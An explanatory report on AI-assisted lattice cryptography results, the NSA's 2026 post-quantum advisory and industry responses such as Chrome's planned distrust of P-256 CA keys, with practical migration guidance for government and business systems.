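The other papers use reductions to support security. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to solve A using any method that solves B. If the reduction is efficient and A is hard, B must be hard too.

The 114-page paper reduces the search for an approximately shortest vector to several other problems, including LWE, though the reduction to LWE needs a quantum computer. A fast attack on the LWE problems it covers would therefore give a fast quantum way to find short vectors, which researchers have sought for decades. The 95-page paper starts from the dual attack, a known method of solving LWE with short vectors from a companion lattice. It proves a converse, that an LWE solver would yield short vectors, so the two tasks are about equally hard for a quantum computer when the errors are small. In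 the shortest paper, the model builds a public-key encryption scheme that is secure as long as it is hard to tell lattices with a very short vector from lattices without one. The reduction in that proof runs on an ordinary computer.

These results are conditional. They show that breaking one lattice problem would also break a related one, but they don't prove that any of these problems is hard. They also mainly concern unstructured lattices, so they give little direct support to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers these findings meaningful evidence for the post-quantum security of unstructured lattices. They are an example of the failures that CIRG wants labs to report.

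### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not broken

CIRG's 21 members come from universities and companies and serve in a personal capacity. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He therefore has an interest in their continued use, but he is also unusually well placed to see how they might fail.

Their main finding is that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best known attacks, which are already far out of reach. They used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate its cost. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it needs far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. CIRG calls this scale "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs too large ever to occur. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography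 is still safe* (2026) describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy, which considerably understates it.

The way the standards scale also protects them. The speed-up appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank k. The computation needed for the attack grows very quickly as k increases. This fits CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support.

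Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". After seeing it, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the addition.

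CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future. It doesn't say why, but some reasons are obvious. Aaronson notes that constants "very often are improved", and the first version of an algorithm is usually one its discoverer could prove correct, with little attention to the resources it needs. Estimates of the resources needed to break RSA-2048 with a quantum computer have also fallen steeply. AI models can now help with this work too, as CIRG's own resource estimate shows.

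The attack would have to improve enormously to matter. Making it a billion times faster would reduce an exponent of more than 1,000 by only 30, and ML-KEM-512 is designed to be about as hard to break as AES-128. Ordinary tuning will not make up that difference. An attacker would probably need a new idea that removed most of the dependence on the rank, and CIRG leaves open whether anyone will find one.

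### Is ML-KEM "affected"?

Press accounts described the result in different ways. The summary of *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (Newsroom America, 2026) calls it a breakthrough "affecting two post-quantum standards". *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) describes it as a "theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA". The subheading of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) says the research weakens the mathematics behind the standards "only slightly".

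CIRG assesses that ML-KEM is as strong as before. The new attack needs more computing resources than the old ones, so ML-KEM-512 has lost no bits of security. The phrase "only slightly" therefore overstates the weakening of the keys people use. But the change in the underlying mathematics is very large, because the attack time falls from exponential to quasi-polynomial.

"Affected" fairly describes confidence in the standards. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considered both standards among the strongest public-key methods available. Ryan uses the word carefully, saying that the security analyses of the standards could be affected and that cryptographers should reassess key strengths. He advises people already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.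 NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

### Why the joint statement is probably about something else

The statement's wording suggests that results other than Anthropic's lattice papers prompted the warning, though some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many readers connected the statement to those papers because the agencies issued it two days after Anthropic published them.

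The text posted by the NSA attributes the discoveries to "companies", and *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) also describes private warnings from more than one company. The lattice papers came from Anthropic alone. This difference isn't conclusive, because officials could also have been counting the lattice attacks that grew out of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

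The phrase "currently in use" suggests older methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, but it doesn't exclude ML-KEM, which browsers already use on a large scale. The agencies also said in the same sentence that the discoveries "impact the security" of this cryptography, which is more helpful because CIRG had just found that the lattice attack makes the deployed standards no easier to break.

US officials' description of the threat that day is a better clue. Matishak and Martin reported that the officials placed it "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". The lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer, so listing it as a separate danger would be odd. The NSA's advice is also a poor fit for that algorithm, because it told people to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which in practice mostly means ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A weakness in those two standards might justify continuing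 the move, as CIRG advised, but it would hardly be a reason to speed it up.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that Anthropic's lattice work is separate from the unpublished discoveries that led US officials to call for a faster switch, The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. OpenAI and Anthropic's statement of 6 December also suggests this, because it concerns weaknesses that the companies had not made public, while the lattice papers had been public since 30 November.

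## What does the NSA tell owners of the most sensitive government systems to do?

On 2 December the NSA published a press release and the advisory "Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum". In them, it tells the people responsible for National Security Systems (NSS) to find their old public-key cryptography, replace what they can and stop buying equipment whose cryptography cannot be changed. Most of this was already policy, but the NSA has added urgency, examples of algorithms to look for and temporary options for systems that cannot switch yet.

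### Who has to follow it

The NSA addresses its advisory to "owners, operators, and vendors" of national security systems (NSS). The owner might be a military command, the operator a contractor that runs its network, and the vendor a company that makes the routers. The advisory is not binding, but NSS owners are already under rules that are. NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ* traces the agency's authority to a presidential directive, a 2002 information security law and a Defense Department instruction. That authority covers both classified and unclassified NSS. The rules apply to vendors mostly through contracts.

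The most important rule at the moment is Policy 15 of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. According to the NSA's 1 October summary (NSA, 2026), all new commercial national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 owners must phase out older systems that cannot.

In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. A message these owners send this month might therefore still be sensitive in 2101.

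### The two CNSA lists

The NSA's list of approved algorithms is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA). Version 1.0 dates from 2015, and version 2.0, the post-quantum list, dates from 2022. According to Stern, the committee updated Policy 15 in 2025 to deprecate version 1.0. In the table, ECDH is the elliptic-curve method for key establishment, and ECDSA is the one for signatures.

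| Purpose | CNSA 1.0 | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES-256 | AES-256 |
| Key establishment | ECDH on P-384; Diffie–Hellman or RSA of at least 3,072 bits | ML-KEM-1024 |
| General signatures | ECDSA on P-384; RSA of at least 3,072 bits | ML-DSA-87 |
| Software and firmware signatures | As for general signatures | ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS |
| General hashing | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
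| Hashing inside hardware, such as at startup | No separate entry | SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 |

ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 are the largest versions of the two standards. ML-KEM-1024 uses a four-by-four grid of 256-wide blocks, which gives 1,024 unknowns, and ML-DSA-87 uses an eight-by-seven grid. The NSA (2024) was asking for the largest versions at every classification level before NIST had finished the standards. ML-KEM-768, which browsers commonly use, is therefore not on the list.

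The acquisition requirement begins on 1 January 2027, 30 days after the advisory. Otto reported that new acquisitions must "use" quantum-resistant algorithms from that date, but according to the NSA's October summary, new systems only have to be capable of supporting them. A router that shipped with ML-KEM installed but switched off would seem to meet the requirement in the NSA's summary but not the one Otto described. Buyers who want protection as well as compliance can require that the algorithms be both supported and switched on.

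Buyers may struggle to find suitable products. The NSA tells them to prioritize "appropriately validated" ones, which generally means that a laboratory has tested the cryptographic code against the federal standard FIPS 140-3. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports in *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) that only 16 post-quantum implementations had that certification in September, and he sees no sign that the process is getting faster. The government body that oversees product testing for national security systems (NSS) did not issue a policy letter on post-quantum implementation until August, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

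### Six steps, some of which have to wait

gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists the advisory's six headings. In plain words, they are:

1. Find out where the organization uses cryptography.
2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates, the systems that issue them and code signing.
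5. Update software and firmware so that they can use post-quantum methods.
6. Triage the systems that cannot change, and watch for weak cryptography that remains.

The NSA's press release has a shorter version: inventory, assess risk, then triage and implement.

Dalton notes that an owner cannot issue new certificates in step 4 before setting up the authorities in step 3. Owners can change some settings at once, but the whole list will take months or years. He therefore distinguishes "immediately begin" from "immediately finish", and warns that trying to finish immediately would cause outages. That is a sensible reading of "Immediate" in the title, because a command network that fails during a rushed upgrade helps an enemy.

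### What to look for in the inventory

The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reproduces the inventory instruction, and Garrett quotes the same passage. In it, the NSA tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. They should look particularly for algorithms on neither CNSA list, and the NSA gives these examples:

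| Look for | What it means |
|---|---|
| DSA | An old signature method that elliptic-curve signatures largely replaced |
| Curves other than P-384 or P-521, for ECDH or ECDSA | Includes P-256, which the NSA does not name |
| EdDSA | A signature family that includes Ed25519, built on a form of Curve25519 |
| Deprecated Diffie–Hellman groups | Older settings for key establishment without elliptic curves |
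| Pairing-based cryptography | Specialized methods that use a map between groups of curve points |

RSA is missing from the examples. Garrett finds this odd because CNSA 1.0 requires RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so shorter ones belong in the inventory too. The omission has prompted much of the speculation about what the AI companies found, but it does not exempt RSA-2048, because the instruction covers everything outside the two lists and RSA-2048 is on neither.

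An inventory that covered only the named examples could miss most of what an organization has. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates Artemis sees across its customers use RSA-2048, and none are post-quantum. Those customers may differ considerably from NSS owners, who should have already stopped using RSA-2048 under CNSA 1.0.

The same algorithm can also appear in several parts of one system. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) found P-256 in three parts of the system that US phone companies use to sign caller ID: the token on each call, the carriers' certificates and the signed list of trusted certificate authorities. A carrier that gets a P-384 certificate cannot use it to sign the usual P-256 token, so it helps to record who else has to change before a replacement will work.

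In the press release, the NSA adds "firmware validation mechanisms" to the inventory. A device checks its firmware internally when it starts, so a network scan will usually miss these mechanisms and the owner has to ask the vendor about them.

### Assessing the risk

The NSA doesn't set out a method for this step in the press release. For encrypted traffic, the simplest approach is to add the time needed for the upgrade to the time the contents must stay secret. Suppose a link carries secrets that must be kept for 75 years, and the upgrade takes four years. The last message encrypted with the old method goes out in late 2030 and needs protection until 2105. It would be rash to assume that P-384 will stay secure that long. A link that carries only next week's delivery schedule is less urgent.

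For signatures, the owner needs to ask how long devices will keep trusting the old key and what a forger could do with it. A forged signature on a router's firmware could expose a whole base, while one on a printer's status page might matter little.

The cost of an attack also matters, and the agencies have not published it. Garrett gives the example of older TPMs, key-storage chips that support only RSA-2048 and P-256 and sign much more slowly with RSA. He estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key inside the chip may still be safer than a stronger key in an ordinary file, but Garrett doesn't know what breaking P-256 costs. An NSS owner has less reason to rely on this argument, since a foreign intelligence service can pay far more than a criminal.

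### TLS 1.3 and the permission to use hybrids

TLS is the protocol that protects web connections, much email and some virtual private networks. Stanger (2026) explained in conference slides that only TLS 1.3 will get post-quantum algorithms, because earlier versions are frozen. A server that still runs TLS 1.2 has to move to TLS 1.3 before it can use ML-KEM.

TLS 1.3 also dropped a form of key establishment in which the browser encrypted a secret with the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone who recorded those sessions and later obtained that key could read them all. The "approved" settings in the advisory's second step matter because TLS 1.3 still allows P-256 and Curve25519. Stanger listed a published CNSA 1.0 profile for TLS, but in March the CNSA 2.0 profile was still a draft.

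Valsorda reproduces a further instruction: "If needing a hybrid key exchange, configure according to IETF RFC 10024 specifications." The IETF writes Internet protocols. In a hybrid exchange with Curve25519 and ML-KEM, the browser's first message contains a point on the curve and an ML-KEM public key. The server replies with its own point and a secret wrapped under the ML-KEM key. The two machines now share two secrets. They join these end to end and derive the session key from the result, so an attacker needs both secrets.

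The NSA had shown little enthusiasm for hybrids. In April 2024 it said that it did not approve unfinished or unvalidated CNSA 2.0 algorithms for NSS missions, "even in hybrid modes", according to wolfSSL's *CNSA 2.0 Update Part 1*. Stern (2025) announced in *Updates to the CNSA 2.0 FAQ* that the agency had added context on its views.

Valsorda describes the new instruction as a break with all previous NSA recommendations. He thinks it permits the combination of Curve25519 and ML-KEM-768 because that is the most widely available way to get post-quantum protection quickly. He also thinks the instruction supports an innocent explanation of the old position, that the NSA just wanted to keep things simple. A hybrid needs more code and more testing, and its users have to migrate again when they drop the older algorithm.

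The change may be smaller than Valsorda suggests. The 2024 restriction applied to unfinished and unvalidated algorithms, and NIST finished ML-KEM four months later. The new instruction also begins with "if", so the NSA permits hybrids without recommending them. The popular combination doesn't match the NSA's list, which requires ML-KEM-1024 and doesn't include Curve25519. Valsorda quotes a footnote in which the NSA says that CNSA 2.0 remains the specific guidance for NSS. An NSS owner would therefore do best to use ML-KEM-1024 wherever both ends support it, and a hybrid to connect to systems that need one.

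### The fallback for roots

Certificates are harder to change than key establishment. A post-quantum certificate needs a certificate authority that can issue it and devices that can verify it, and many networks have neither.

For these cases the NSA allows older algorithms. It tells operators who are updating their infrastructure to check that roots use at least RSA-3072 or P-384, in a passage that Valsorda and Garrett both quote. In a footnote it adds that 2K, meaning RSA-2048, "may be required for legacy support in certain instances". Valsorda turns this into an order of preference: ML-DSA if possible, then RSA-3072 or P-384, and RSA-2048 only if nothing else will work.

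An owner who followed CNSA 1.0 already has the middle kind of root. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) would have expected those two choices in the advisory with or without a new attack. The fallback is more useful to owners with exceptions to resolve and to vendors who used a commercial design in a government product.

It is harder to explain why the NSA tolerates RSA-2048 for legacy systems but does not mention P-256, which NIST rates higher. Garrett suggests two possible reasons. The first is that some old software may support only RSA-2048, while the NSA may not know of any that supports P-256 but not P-384. The second is that P-256 may now be weaker than RSA-2048.

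A large quantum computer would break both RSA-3072 and P-384, so an owner who installs a root that uses either one will have to replace it again. It makes sense to give the new root a short lifetime and plan its replacement now.

Hurst warns that installing a new root doesn't remove the danger from the old one. Suppose a laptop trusts an old P-256 root and a new ML-DSA root. An attacker who can forge P-256 signatures can issue a certificate under the old root, and the laptop will accept it. The stronger root does little good until the owner removes the old one from every device.

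### Why firmware comes first

The NSA gives priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". For example, an agency might buy a device in January 2027 and expect to run it until January 2047. When the device starts, code in its permanent memory checks the signature on a small program called the loader. The loader checks the operating system, which then checks later updates. The code in permanent memory supports only one signature method, P-256, and the maker cannot rewrite that code.

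In 2030 the agency can update the operating system to use ML-KEM for traffic and ML-DSA for certificates, but this doesn't change the first check. If someone learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2035, they can sign their own loader and the device will run it. Their code then starts before the newer protections and can turn them all off. The agency must accept this risk for 12 years or buy another device. The NSA reports Stern as saying that quantum-resistant algorithms can often run on existing hardware, but that doesn't help when the hardware can't accept them.

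CNSA 2.0 includes LMS and XMSS for signing updates, and the NSA was encouraging vendors to use these hash-based signatures in 2024. An LMS signer first creates a large batch of keys, each good for one signature. It hashes their public halves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains. The device that will receive the updates stores that value. Each update comes with a one-time signature and the few hashes that connect the signature's key to the stored value. The device needs only a hash function to check the signature, so an attack on elliptic curves or lattices would not help a forger.

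But the vendor has to plan the signing carefully. A tree ten levels high has 1,024 one-time keys, and a company that signs one release a week for twenty years needs 1,040. The vendor must also keep an exact record of which keys it has used, because two signatures from the same one-time key can give an attacker enough to forge another. Restoring the signing server from last month's backup could cause the vendor to reuse a key.

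ML-DSA-87 avoids this bookkeeping, but its signatures take 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and may not fit on a startup chip with little memory. This is one reason the NSA asks for cryptographic agility, which it describes partly as having enough processing power, memory and capacity for later algorithms. Agility also matters because the NSA's advice can change more than once while a twenty-year device is in use. Bellovin recalls that the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 told those who had not moved to avoid spending much on it and prepare for quantum-resistant methods.

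Agility also creates a security problem, because a device that can accept a new verification method must distinguish a genuine change from an attacker's. If the device checks the change with the old signature method, the owner has to switch before anyone can forge its signatures. Once forgery is possible, an attacker could use the same process to make their own change.

### Triage for equipment that cannot change

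The advisory's last step covers equipment that no update will fix. The NSA wants owners to plan for it, including replacing hardware where necessary, and to track and report vulnerable systems under the rules that apply. Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, told gHale that most organizations have not budgeted for this.

Until the replacement arrives, the owner can reduce what an attacker could reach. For example, the owner might put a device with weak firmware checks on an isolated network, with no remote updates. The NSA also asks for "live detection" of weak cryptography. Monitoring tools can detect which key-establishment method two machines choose at the start of a TLS connection, so they can find a forgotten server that still uses P-256. They are less useful against forgery, because a forged signature passes the same mathematical check as a real one. The owner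 would have to notice something else, such as firmware that the vendor never released.

### A router with P-256 firmware signatures

For example, a military command might want a new router for a classified network in early 2027 and plan to keep it for twenty years. The vendor's router supports ML-KEM-1024 for traffic but checks its firmware with P-256. The command already owns forty routers of an older model that checks firmware the same way.

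The vendor's data sheet mentions ML-KEM prominently but doesn't cover firmware, so the command asks the vendor about it. In its inventory, the command records that the router checks its loader with P-256, which is on neither CNSA list. It also records that the public key is in permanent memory and that only the vendor can sign updates.

A forger would still have to install the firmware on the router, perhaps by using a stolen administrator password or intercepting a shipment on its way to the base. That is hard for a criminal but realistic for a foreign intelligence service, which could then copy or redirect everything that crosses the router. The chance in any one year may be small, but the command has to accept that risk for twenty years.

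Hurst suggests asking the vendor to show how to change the algorithm that the device uses to verify firmware. If this requires replacing the board, the command should buy something else or wait for a new board. If the vendor says the chip already supports LMS and a setting turns it on, that is acceptable only if the same setting turns P-256 off, because a router that accepts either signature is no safer than one that accepts only P-256.

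P-384 would not be a good compromise for the vendor to offer. The router is a new acquisition, so the January requirement applies, and a P-384 key in permanent memory would leave the command with the same problem when a quantum computer arrives. However, Mattke (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else*, reads the fallback as covering new roots of trust generally, which might include this key.

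The forty older routers need a separate plan. The command schedules their replacement before 2030, starting with those that carry the most sensitive traffic. Meanwhile, it blocks remote updates and compares each new firmware file with a hash it gets from the vendor through a separate channel.

**Contract.** The command could ask for the following terms:

- From delivery, the router verifies its loader and all later firmware with LMS or ML-DSA-87.
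- The vendor demonstrates that the router rejects firmware with a valid P-256 signature.
- The vendor supplies proof of validation, or accepts a deadline for it and a refund if it misses the deadline.
- The chip has enough spare memory and processing power for a second post-quantum signature method.
- If the vendor uses LMS, it documents how many signatures it can make and how it prevents reuse after restoring a backup.
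- If the vendor cannot replace a broken firmware algorithm by update, it replaces the boards at its own expense.

The vendor may object that no other customer asks for this. Hurst thinks a public advisory helps because the buyer can cite it when the procurement office questions the extra requirements, and because every competing vendor has seen the same text.

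## What are other organizations asked to do, and what have they done?

Owners of National Security Systems must follow rules, but the joint statement only makes a request of other organizations, with no deadline or penalty. A day later, Google, which makes the Chrome browser, set the first firm date for ordinary websites.

### A request to industry

The agencies write that it is "incumbent upon industry and the government to work together" to upgrade digital infrastructure, and they later assign "responsibility" to leading companies. In the text that the NSA posted, they cite no law requiring a private company to adopt post-quantum cryptography, although "incumbent" and "responsibility" sound legal. They also set no rule that an organization such as a hospital would break by ignoring the statement.

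In return, the agencies say the administration will support companies "individually and collectively". According to InoSMI's full Russian translation (2026) of the joint statement, they also say the administration is working to give operators of critical infrastructure the information and technical means to modernize their systems. The information may be more valuable than the technical means, because a power company that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which equipment to replace first. The agencies don't explain how operators would get this information.

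Binding rules come from sources other than the joint statement. Executive Order 14412 sets deadlines for federal agencies, and the NSA's requirements apply to its suppliers mostly through contracts. A company that sells routers to both the Army and a supermarket chain has to meet those requirements only for the Army. Browser makers also set rules for certificate authorities, and browsers reject certificates from an authority that breaks them. For a company that only runs a website, the browser makers' rules matter more than what the agencies published on 2 December.

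### Eight companies, not nine

The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said in a two-sentence statement that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and are working to help organizations and governments carry it out (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). They give no dates and don't mention the undisclosed findings.

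The companies describe the guidance as urging organizations to move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms. But they link to the joint statement, in which the agencies name neither NIST nor any algorithm. The detailed advice that day was in the NSA advisory, which was for owners of sensitive government systems, so the companies were in effect extending it to everyone.

In *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, Eddy (2026) counted nine companies. The copies posted by Anthropic and OpenAI both list eight, and Paoletto reported the same eight. The ninth may be CrowdStrike, a security company tagged in Eddy's article but not among the eight.

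The announcement gives no reason to think the danger has already arrived, though Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, wrote that it left many observers wondering. The announcement matters in practice because the signers run the largest clouds and make most of the popular browsers, so they can upgrade many customers who never read it.

### Faster schedules

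Anthropic and OpenAI made a more specific commitment on 5 December, which Johnson reported the next day. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography "several years out", but the text Anthropic (2026) posted moves this to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

The two companies know what the weaknesses are, and their schedule suggests that they consider the threat serious but don't expect attacks within weeks. June would be far too late if they did, and they would have little reason to squeeze several years of work into about six months if they thought the weaknesses were harmless. But both companies want to look responsible, and both hold secrets, including the models themselves, that a foreign intelligence service would pay a lot for, so their timetable isn't a good guide for a small business such as a dentist's office.

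The companies don't say which systems are critical or whether the dates cover signatures as well as encryption. They also depend on other organizations. For example, a public website can't switch to a post-quantum certificate until a certificate authority issues one and browsers accept it.

Cloudflare has moved its own post-quantum target from 2029 to the end of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). It aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March. Cloudflare says 73% of human connections to its network already use post-quantum key establishment.

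### Chrome's deadline

Google announced on 3 December that it intends Chrome to stop trusting CA keys on the P-256 curve from 15 March 2027. Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate depends on such a key. Hurst explains that the rule starts with Chrome 164 and applies to every certificate from a publicly trusted CA, whenever the CA issued it. It doesn't apply to private CAs that an organization has added to Chrome for its own use.

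Chrome will check the keys of the root and intermediate CAs but not, for now, the site's own key. A site with a P-256 key will keep working if none of the CA keys above it in the chain use that curve. Google still strongly encourages operators to replace P-256 site keys.

The replacement certificate has to come from a CA that doesn't use P-256, "ideally" one that meets CNSA 1.0, the NSA's older algorithm list. An intermediate CA with an RSA-2048 key would pass Chrome's test but wouldn't meet Google's recommendation, because CNSA 1.0 requires a longer RSA key.

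### Why the intermediate matters more than the site

Suppose a bank gets its certificate from a CA that uses only RSA-3072. An attacker works out the private key of a P-256 intermediate at a different CA, one the bank has never dealt with. The attacker creates a new key pair, writes a certificate that ties the bank's web address to the new public key, and signs it with the intermediate's private key.

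The attacker then needs to direct a customer to the wrong server, perhaps by running the Wi-Fi in a café. The customer's browser checks that the address matches, that the intermediate's signature is valid and that a trusted root has certified the intermediate. All three checks succeed, because browsers generally accept certificates from any trusted CA for any site. The customer sees a normal page and types in a password. The bank did nothing wrong and had no good way to prevent the attack.

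With the same stolen key, the attacker can do this to any other site for almost nothing. Breaking the bank's own key would let the attacker impersonate only the bank, and only until its certificate expired. If each key cost a hypothetical $20 million to break, impersonating a thousand sites through their own keys would cost $20 billion, while breaking one intermediate's key would cost $20 million. An expensive attack would therefore threaten CAs long before it threatened most websites.

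As another safeguard, Chrome expects certificates to carry signed receipts from public logs, so a forger would have to either leave a public trace or forge the receipts too. But many logs have signed their receipts with P-256, so a forger who could break that curve might be able to forge both the certificate and its receipts.

Chrome's rule protects only Chrome users, because other browsers and apps that still trust the old intermediate would accept the forged certificate. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans the same measure for its Edge browser on the same date. The plan includes WebView2, a component that desktop programs use to display web pages, so a company's office software could show the warning even if nobody opens a browser.

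### Who has to do the work

According to Google, about 25% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 CA. Hurst counted separately using public logs and found about 23%. Hurst also found 340 P-256 CA certificates, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners that Chrome trusts. The second column below gives the share of all unexpired certificates that depend on each owner's P-256 keys.

| CA owner | Share of certificates | P-256 intermediates | Intermediates on larger curves |
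|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 | 0 |
| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 | 30 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 | 48 |
| Five others together | Under 0.1% | 76 | 90 |

Having fewer keys to retire doesn't necessarily make the change easier. Sectigo has the most, but it already has intermediates on larger curves. Google's CA has only nine, but it has no larger-curve intermediate to switch to, so it has to create some or issue from RSA instead. Hurst notes that Google, whose browser sets the rule, also runs the CA with the most certificates to move, and that the move falls at a time of year when most operations teams avoid changes.

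Most website owners won't notice, because nearly all of the certificates in question expire before 15 March and the CA or hosting provider will normally supply a suitable replacement at renewal. The exceptions are likely to be sites where somebody installs certificates by hand. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, already uses P-384 for its elliptic-curve intermediate certificates.

### Mozilla explains more and promises less

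Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also announced on 3 December that it was moving away from P-256. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) contrasts this with Google's announcement, which set a hard deadline and gave no reason beyond "increased urgency". Mozilla's cryptographers, Dennis Jackson and John Schanck, explained their reasoning but made fewer commitments.

They wrote that nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were. They assumed a substantial advance in non-quantum attacks on at least one widely used public-key system, and thought well-resourced states could then pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. Mozilla was therefore planning for one of the cases that the agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" leaves open.

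Firefox will also need post-quantum certificates. Antipov (2026) warns in the headline *Постквантовые сертификаты добрались до Firefox, но праздновать пока рано* that it is too early to celebrate their arrival. Google says most other major browsers have announced support for the same new design Chrome will use.

### Britain keeps its timetable

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the NSA advisory by referring organizations to a timetable it had published in 2025. According to Hurst's summary, the NCSC advises organizations that protect high-value data, run critical systems or have complicated dependencies to finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031. It still recommends a measured approach for most other users and systems.

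The British knew about the undisclosed findings. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that UK officials saw "no immediate threat".

American and British advice differs less than the headlines suggest. The NSA told the owners of military and intelligence systems to act immediately, and their British counterparts would fall into the NCSC's first group. The joint statement is a better comparison because it also addresses industry in general. It asks everyone to upgrade "expeditiously", while the NCSC gives one group a date and tells the rest not to rush, which a small business will find easier to use.

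But the NCSC chose its dates before anyone had reported these weaknesses. If a classical attack that needed little computing power appeared in 2028, an organization exactly on schedule could still be vulnerable. A British shop whose certificate depends on a P-256 CA also can't wait for the NCSC's dates, because it has to replace the certificate by March if it wants customers who use Chrome.

### Key exchange comes first

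An accounting firm might have a website where clients upload tax records, an app for staff, and an old office device for remote access. It can't replace all its cryptography at once. Specialists generally recommend starting with post-quantum key exchange, then moving to signatures and certificates, and finally dealing with equipment that nobody can update.

The first reason for this order is "harvest now, decrypt later." The firm can't get back tax records that somebody has already copied, but a better certificate installed in 2028 protects it against forgery from then on.

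The other reason is that the work is often easy. 1Password, which makes a password manager, changed a single policy on its servers to offer the hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM to customers with compatible browsers, a step it announced in March. *How we deployed post-quantum TLS without any code changes* (Martin, 2026) describes how the company later extended this to all its own apps by updating one software component. Not every firm will find it so simple, because 1Password controls both its servers and its apps, while a firm like the accounting firm may depend on a supplier for each.

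*Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026) is a site that tests web servers and browsers for the hybrid. Chrome, Edge and Firefox have supported it since late 2024 and Safari since September 2025, so for a public website the server is usually the part to fix. The site warns about some common problems:

- The server may still run a version of TLS older than 1.3.
- Someone may have listed the permitted key-exchange methods years ago to keep out weak ones. That list replaces the software's defaults, so it can also switch off the hybrid.
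- Security products that intercept connections may not support the hybrid even when the browser and server do.

If the firm can't turn on the hybrid yet, the site recommends P-384 as a stopgap. P-384 also works with the older TLS 1.2, but it doesn't protect against a future quantum computer, so it does little for tax records that someone intercepts now and keeps for decades.

The hybrid contains Curve25519, which the same site marks as a failure when used alone. Including it does not weaken the connection, which would still be as secure as ML-KEM alone if the curve were broken.

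### Certificates have to wait for the CAs

The accounting firm can't buy a post-quantum certificate for its public website yet. Let's Encrypt tells its users that nothing changes today. When it has post-quantum certificates, it will provide them free to anyone who uses ACME, the protocol that lets a server request and renew certificates automatically.

Signature size is one reason for the delay. Even the smallest version of ML-DSA has signatures of 2,420 bytes, and a browser normally receives several signatures when it connects. Google and Cloudflare plan to reduce the amount of signature data with Merkle Tree Certificates. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* that these will replace Cloudflare's current certificates in 2027.

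A CA that uses this design puts a large batch of certificates into a tree of hashes, much like the tree of one-time keys in LMS, and signs the single value at the top. If the browser already has that value, the website only has to send the hashes that connect its own certificate to it. For a batch of about a million certificates, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The server still has to sign each new connection, but it no longer has to send a large signature from every CA above it.

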